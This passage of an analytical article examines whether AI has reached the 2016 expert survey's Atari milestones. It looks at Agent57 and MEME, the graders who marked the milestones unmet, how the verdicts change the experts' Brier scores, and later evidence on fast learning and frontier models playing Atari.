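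AI Business reported the all-games forecast in a quotation from Georgios Yannakakis of the University of Malta, who rounded it to nine years and compared it with six for StarCraft. The rounded figure correctly gives 2025 if readers count from the 2016 survey, but it gives 2026 if they count from the paper's publication in 2017.

Under both framings, respondents expected the StarCraft milestone before the all-games Atari milestone. They gave StarCraft a 50% chance after five years, compared with ten years for Atari, and a 70% chance within ten years, compared with 50% for Atari. Yannakakis found this order strange because "Some Atari games are hard, but nothing like StarCraft." He is right that StarCraft is harder, but a lab could build a program for StarCraft alone and give it any knowledge of the game that helped. The Atari milestone rules out such knowledge and requires success on every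 game. A respondent could reasonably expect a specialized StarCraft program before a general method that mastered even the hardest Atari games.

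## Whether the milestones have been reached

The all-games milestone was probably feasible by 2020, when DeepMind published Agent57, although two later gradings of the survey mark it as unmet. The 20-minute milestone is still open. Most research on fast learning gives programs about two hours of play per game, so it is unclear what they could do in 20 minutes.

### Agent57

*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot et al., 2020) presented the first program to beat the human baseline on all 57 benchmark games. The best earlier programs beat it on 51 or 52 and learned almost nothing on some of the rest. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans with a learned model of the game, scored 27,469% of human level on Beam Rider but did no better than random play on Venture. The table compares Agent57 with earlier DeepMind programs. The last column shows a score near the bottom of each program's range, as a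 percentage of human level.

| Program | Games above the human baseline | Median score | 5th-percentile score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 51 | 2,382% | 0.03% |
| R2D2 | 52 | 1,936% | 50% |
| Never Give Up | 51 | 1,360% | 64% |
| Agent57 | 57 | 1,933% | 117% |

Agent57 has a lower median score than MuZero, but it did better on the hardest games, which were hard for two reasons. In Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Private Eye and Venture, a player may need hundreds of actions to earn the first points. In Skiing, the game gives the whole score at the end. The player races downhill through gates and loses five seconds for each one missed, so a program has to work out which early moves lost it time.

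Agent57 extends Never Give Up (NGU), which rewards a program for reaching unfamiliar screens as well as for scoring. NGU trains 32 ways of playing, or policies, each with its own discount factor and its own weight on novelty. The reward for policy $j$ is

$$r_j = r^e + \beta_j r^i$$

where $r^e$ is the reward from the game, $r^i$ is the novelty bonus and $\beta_j$ is the weight. The bonus is largest for screens that are new both in the current game and in training as a whole. Agent57 made three changes:

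1. It estimates future points and future novelty with separate networks, because a single network struggled when one reward was much larger than the other.
2. A controller chooses a policy for each game played, favouring those with good recent scores. NGU chose at random, so it spent as much play on useless policies as on good ones.
3. It learns from sequences of 160 steps instead of 80, which helped most on Solaris, another game with delayed rewards.

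Agent57 could master Skiing without doing much worse at the other games because its controller could pick a high discount factor for Skiing and lower ones elsewhere. With DQN's discount factor of 0.99, a point one minute away is worth almost nothing, but with 0.9999, the highest that Agent57 can choose, it keeps about 91% of its value. R2D2 also beat the tester at Skiing when DeepMind fixed its discount factor at 0.9999, but this made it unstable across the full set of games.

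Agent57 passed the human baseline on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion for Skiing, or about 41 years of continuous play. Two years later, *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) described a successor called MEME that beat the baseline on all 57 games within 390 million frames, about 75 days of play. Among other changes, MEME trained all its policies on every piece of experience, while Agent57 had trained only the policy that produced it. This second success on all 57 games makes it less likely that the first was luck, although the two teams overlapped, so it is not an independent replication.

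The survey's definition of "feasible" doesn't take into account the resources needed for all this play. Agent57 came less than four years after the survey, in which the median respondent gave only a 10% chance of success by 2021. If Agent57 counts, the task was feasible from about April 2019, because DeepMind had succeeded by March 2020, less than a year later.

### Grace's case for the all-games milestone

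On 1 April 2020, Grace judged it "more likely than not" that the all-games milestone was feasible. She based this on four premises: that Agent57 had outperformed professional testers, that it had used no game-specific knowledge, that its success extended to all Atari games, and that nothing else was wrong with the result.

For 49 of the games, the baseline comes from DeepMind's professional tester. Grace was less sure about the other eight baselines, but guessed that they met a similar standard. A bigger problem is that some margins are narrow. About three of Agent57's 57 scores were at or below 117% of human level, close enough that a longer time limit or a different published tester score could change the winner. Skiing is close because the tester's average of −4,337 points was already near the best possible score of −3,272. Random play averaged −17,098, so even perfect play would reach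 only 108% of human level.

Grace thought that Agent57 met the condition on game-specific knowledge under the likely meanings of the phrase, though she said she did not know the technical details well. The details mostly support her. Agent57 used the same settings for every game, and its controller learned from play which policy suited each one. DeepMind's knowledge of the games did influence the design, since the team measured its changes on ten difficult games, including Skiing, and allowed higher discount factors than NGU had. But higher discount factors help a program with delayed rewards in general and give it no information about Skiing in particular. Kapturowski and colleagues make a stronger complaint about Go-Explore, another program with similarly general results, which simplified the screen in a way "highly specific to Atari". Even Go-Explore might meet the condition, if it covers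 only knowledge of individual games.

The premise about all Atari games is the least secure. It relies on Grace's inference from the benchmark's mostly random sample, and the results of earlier programs suggest that other games might have required other methods. On Surround, R2D2 got the best possible score, while NGU, which was based on R2D2, played about as badly as a random player. Agent57 could fail in the same way on a game outside the benchmark. But DeepMind presented NGU and Agent57 in the same year, which suggests that it could fix failures on six games quickly.

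Grace knew of no other flaw, but suggested waiting a few weeks in case one came up. One possible flaw is how DeepMind chose its final scores. It averaged each game's results over six training runs and a moving window of 50 episodes, then reported the highest average from any point in training. The peak of a fluctuating average tends to be a little too high. Each average covered about 300 episodes, so the effect should usually be small, but results on Skiing varied a lot and the margin was narrow. Testing the trained networks again would have been more convincing.

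The case that the milestones have been reached is strong for the 57 benchmark games. It is reasonably good for the rest of the Atari 2600's games, but there it depends on what a lab could do with another year.

### Why two graders marked both milestones unmet

Patrick Levermore graded all 32 tasks for the research organization Rethink Priorities in February 2023, in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023). He judged that ten had been achieved and that neither Atari milestone had. Four months later, the writer Scott Alexander also listed both as unmet in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023). The two judgements are not fully independent, since Levermore thanks Alexander for comments on a draft.

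Levermore counted a task as achieved only if an AI system had done it and the lab had said so publicly. He acknowledges that this is conservative. This criterion alone could decide the verdict on the 20-minute milestone, because without a published success the answer is "false", even if a lab could have managed it within a year.

The criterion cannot fully explain his verdict on the all-games milestone, because DeepMind had published Agent57 almost three years earlier. To mark the milestone false, a grader must also think that Agent57 falls short of the wording, most obviously because it was tested on 57 games rather than "all Atari games". A grader who accepts all of DeepMind's scores can still say that nobody has publicly beaten testers on every game. But if the milestone only has to be feasible, success on 57 games is evidence about the others, and Grace's inference is relevant.

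Alexander paraphrased the task as beating "the best human Atari players", but the survey asked about professional testers. His verdict is right for his paraphrase, because Agent57 clearly fails that standard. The median world record, at about 4,400% of the tester's level, is more than double Agent57's median. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still found a large gap five years after Agent57, with an average of 123,000% for the human records and 11,236% for a later program called LBC. A few games with extremely high records can dominate such averages, but the medians also put the human records ahead.

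His verdict also affects his assessment of the experts. He counted six milestones that they had predicted too early and six too late, with only one, Angry Birds, outside their range of likely dates. If AI reached the all-games milestone in 2020, it would be the seventh that they predicted too late and the second outside the range, since 2020 was before the date by which they gave it a 10% chance.

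### What the verdicts do to the experts' score

Levermore measured the forecasts with a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened:

$$B = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the forecast probability for task $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the task was achieved and 0 if not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who gives every task a 50% probability scores 0.25.

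He used only the fixed-probabilities framing and checked what it implied for 5.5 years after the survey, which left a year for a lab to do the work. He then rounded down to the nearest probability the survey had asked about. For the all-games milestone, respondents had given 10% at five years and 50% at ten, so the forecast counts as 10%. The forecast for the 20-minute milestone had already reached 50% at five years, so it counts as 50%.

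| Milestone | Forecast used | Squared error if false | Squared error if true | Overall score if true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-games milestone | 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.2375 |
| 20-minute milestone | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2125 |

With both milestones marked false, the figures in his table give an overall score of 0.2125, which he reports as 0.21. Changing only the all-games milestone to true adds 0.80 to the sum of squared errors and 0.025 to the average. This removes two-thirds of the experts' advantage over someone who answers 50% every time.

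Levermore's main comparison would have the same result if the all-games milestone were judged true. He compared the actual forecasts with four versions in which every date was 1.2 or 1.5 times sooner or later, and the actual forecasts did better than all four. Under his rounding rule, the all-games forecast counts as 10% in every version, so a "true" verdict would raise all the scores by the same amount.

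The 20-minute verdict has no effect on the overall score only because of the rounding, and its effect would be small even without it. A straight line between the respondents' answers gives 54% for the 20-minute milestone and 14% for the all-games milestone at 5.5 years. With those figures, the 20-minute verdict changes the overall score by 0.0025 and the all-games verdict changes it by 0.0225.

### The 2022 and 2023 surveys

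AI Impacts asked about both milestones again in 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues kept all the original tasks, whether or not they thought AI had already achieved them. In 2022, the median respondent gave each milestone even odds of being reached by 2027, according to Alexander's list. That was one year later than in 2016 for the all-games milestone and six years later for the 20-minute milestone.

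The 2027 date is only weak evidence that Agent57 had fallen short. Respondents also gave 2027 for playing poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker, although the program Pluribus had beaten top players in 2019. Some respondents may have assumed that a survey would not ask about tasks AI could already do. Alexander doubts that this is the whole explanation, because the same respondents gave dates four to ten years away for five tasks that he says ChatGPT achieved, and ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey.

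The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents and about 250 answers per task, compared with 38 and 33 answers for the original Atari forecasts. Grace and colleagues show the combined dates on a chart without printing the numbers. On the chart, the 20-minute milestone comes just before fine-tuning a language model, which respondents collectively gave a 50% chance by 2028. The all-games milestone comes a few places later, within ten years. Both dates are later than the 2016 survey's aggregate medians, which were 2023 and 2025.

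Between 2022 and 2023, the forecasts barely moved. Grace and colleagues compared the answers in the fixed-probabilities framing using trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme answers:

| Milestone | Change in the 50% date | Confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-games milestone | 0.4 years later | 2.7 years later to 1.8 years earlier | 0.70 |
| 20-minute milestone | 1.6 years earlier | 0.4 years later to 3.6 years earlier | 0.10 |

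Neither change is statistically significant. The 2023 survey also added researchers from four more publication venues, and for most tasks their forecasts differed from those of the original group by less than a year. For the all-games milestone the gap was 4.5 years, more than three times as large as for any other task. Respondents may have interpreted "all Atari games" differently, or been unsure whether Agent57 had already reached the milestone.

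### Learning from 20 minutes of play

Researchers usually test fast learning with the Atari 100k benchmark. It covers 26 games and allows 100,000 decisions in each, which *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) converts to 1.85 hours of play. That is more than five times the milestone's limit. Play time does not include computing time, and the program in that paper took 17 hours on one graphics card to learn from 1.85 hours of Breakout.

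Even two hours of play is not enough for programs to match the tester on some games. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026), the best program scored 1,204.5 points on Alien and 291.9 on Amidar, against human scores of 7,128 and 1,720, or about 17% of the human score on each. Other games are easier. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) reports a method that beats the human score on more of the 26 games than any method it was compared with, including the well-known DreamerV3.

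But the milestone is to beat novices, who may be far worse than the tester. On the same percentage scale, the beginner whom Bellemare and colleagues tested scored about 21% on H.E.R.O., 9% on Zaxxon, 4% on Asterix and roughly zero or less on Seaquest and Boxing. A program at 15% of the tester's level would beat that beginner on four of those five games. If other novices are similar, today's programs may already beat them on many games after two hours. It is less clear how much of that skill they would have after 20 minutes.

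The choice of games is another difficulty. Kapturowski and colleagues argue that such a small budget encourages researchers to focus on games where exploration is easier, and they doubt that a program could learn some of the others from scratch in two hours. The milestone doesn't require the hardest games, but winning all 26 games would still leave a program three short of half the 57-game benchmark.

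General-purpose AI models might learn faster because they start with broad knowledge from their training. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 Atari games. The game paused while a model chose its next moves, so slow responses were not a disadvantage. The best models generally outscored random play, but programs trained on the individual games came first in 14 of the 16 games where comparison was possible. The models often got the direction of moving objects wrong. When given the full record of their play, they sometimes kept repeating old sequences of actions.

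This study does not show whether the 20-minute milestone has been reached. Fu and colleagues gave the models instructions for each game, which the milestone rules out, but let them play for only 30 seconds at a time and did not compare them with novices. Newer models were also available by the time the study came out in November 2026. The results do point to one obstacle, the amount of data a model would have to store. The full record of a 30-second run could exceed 100,000 tokens, the small units of text and images that a model processes. At that rate, 20 minutes of play would take about four million. A model could avoid storing all of this by updating its network during practice, as DQN does, but the models in the study did not learn that way.
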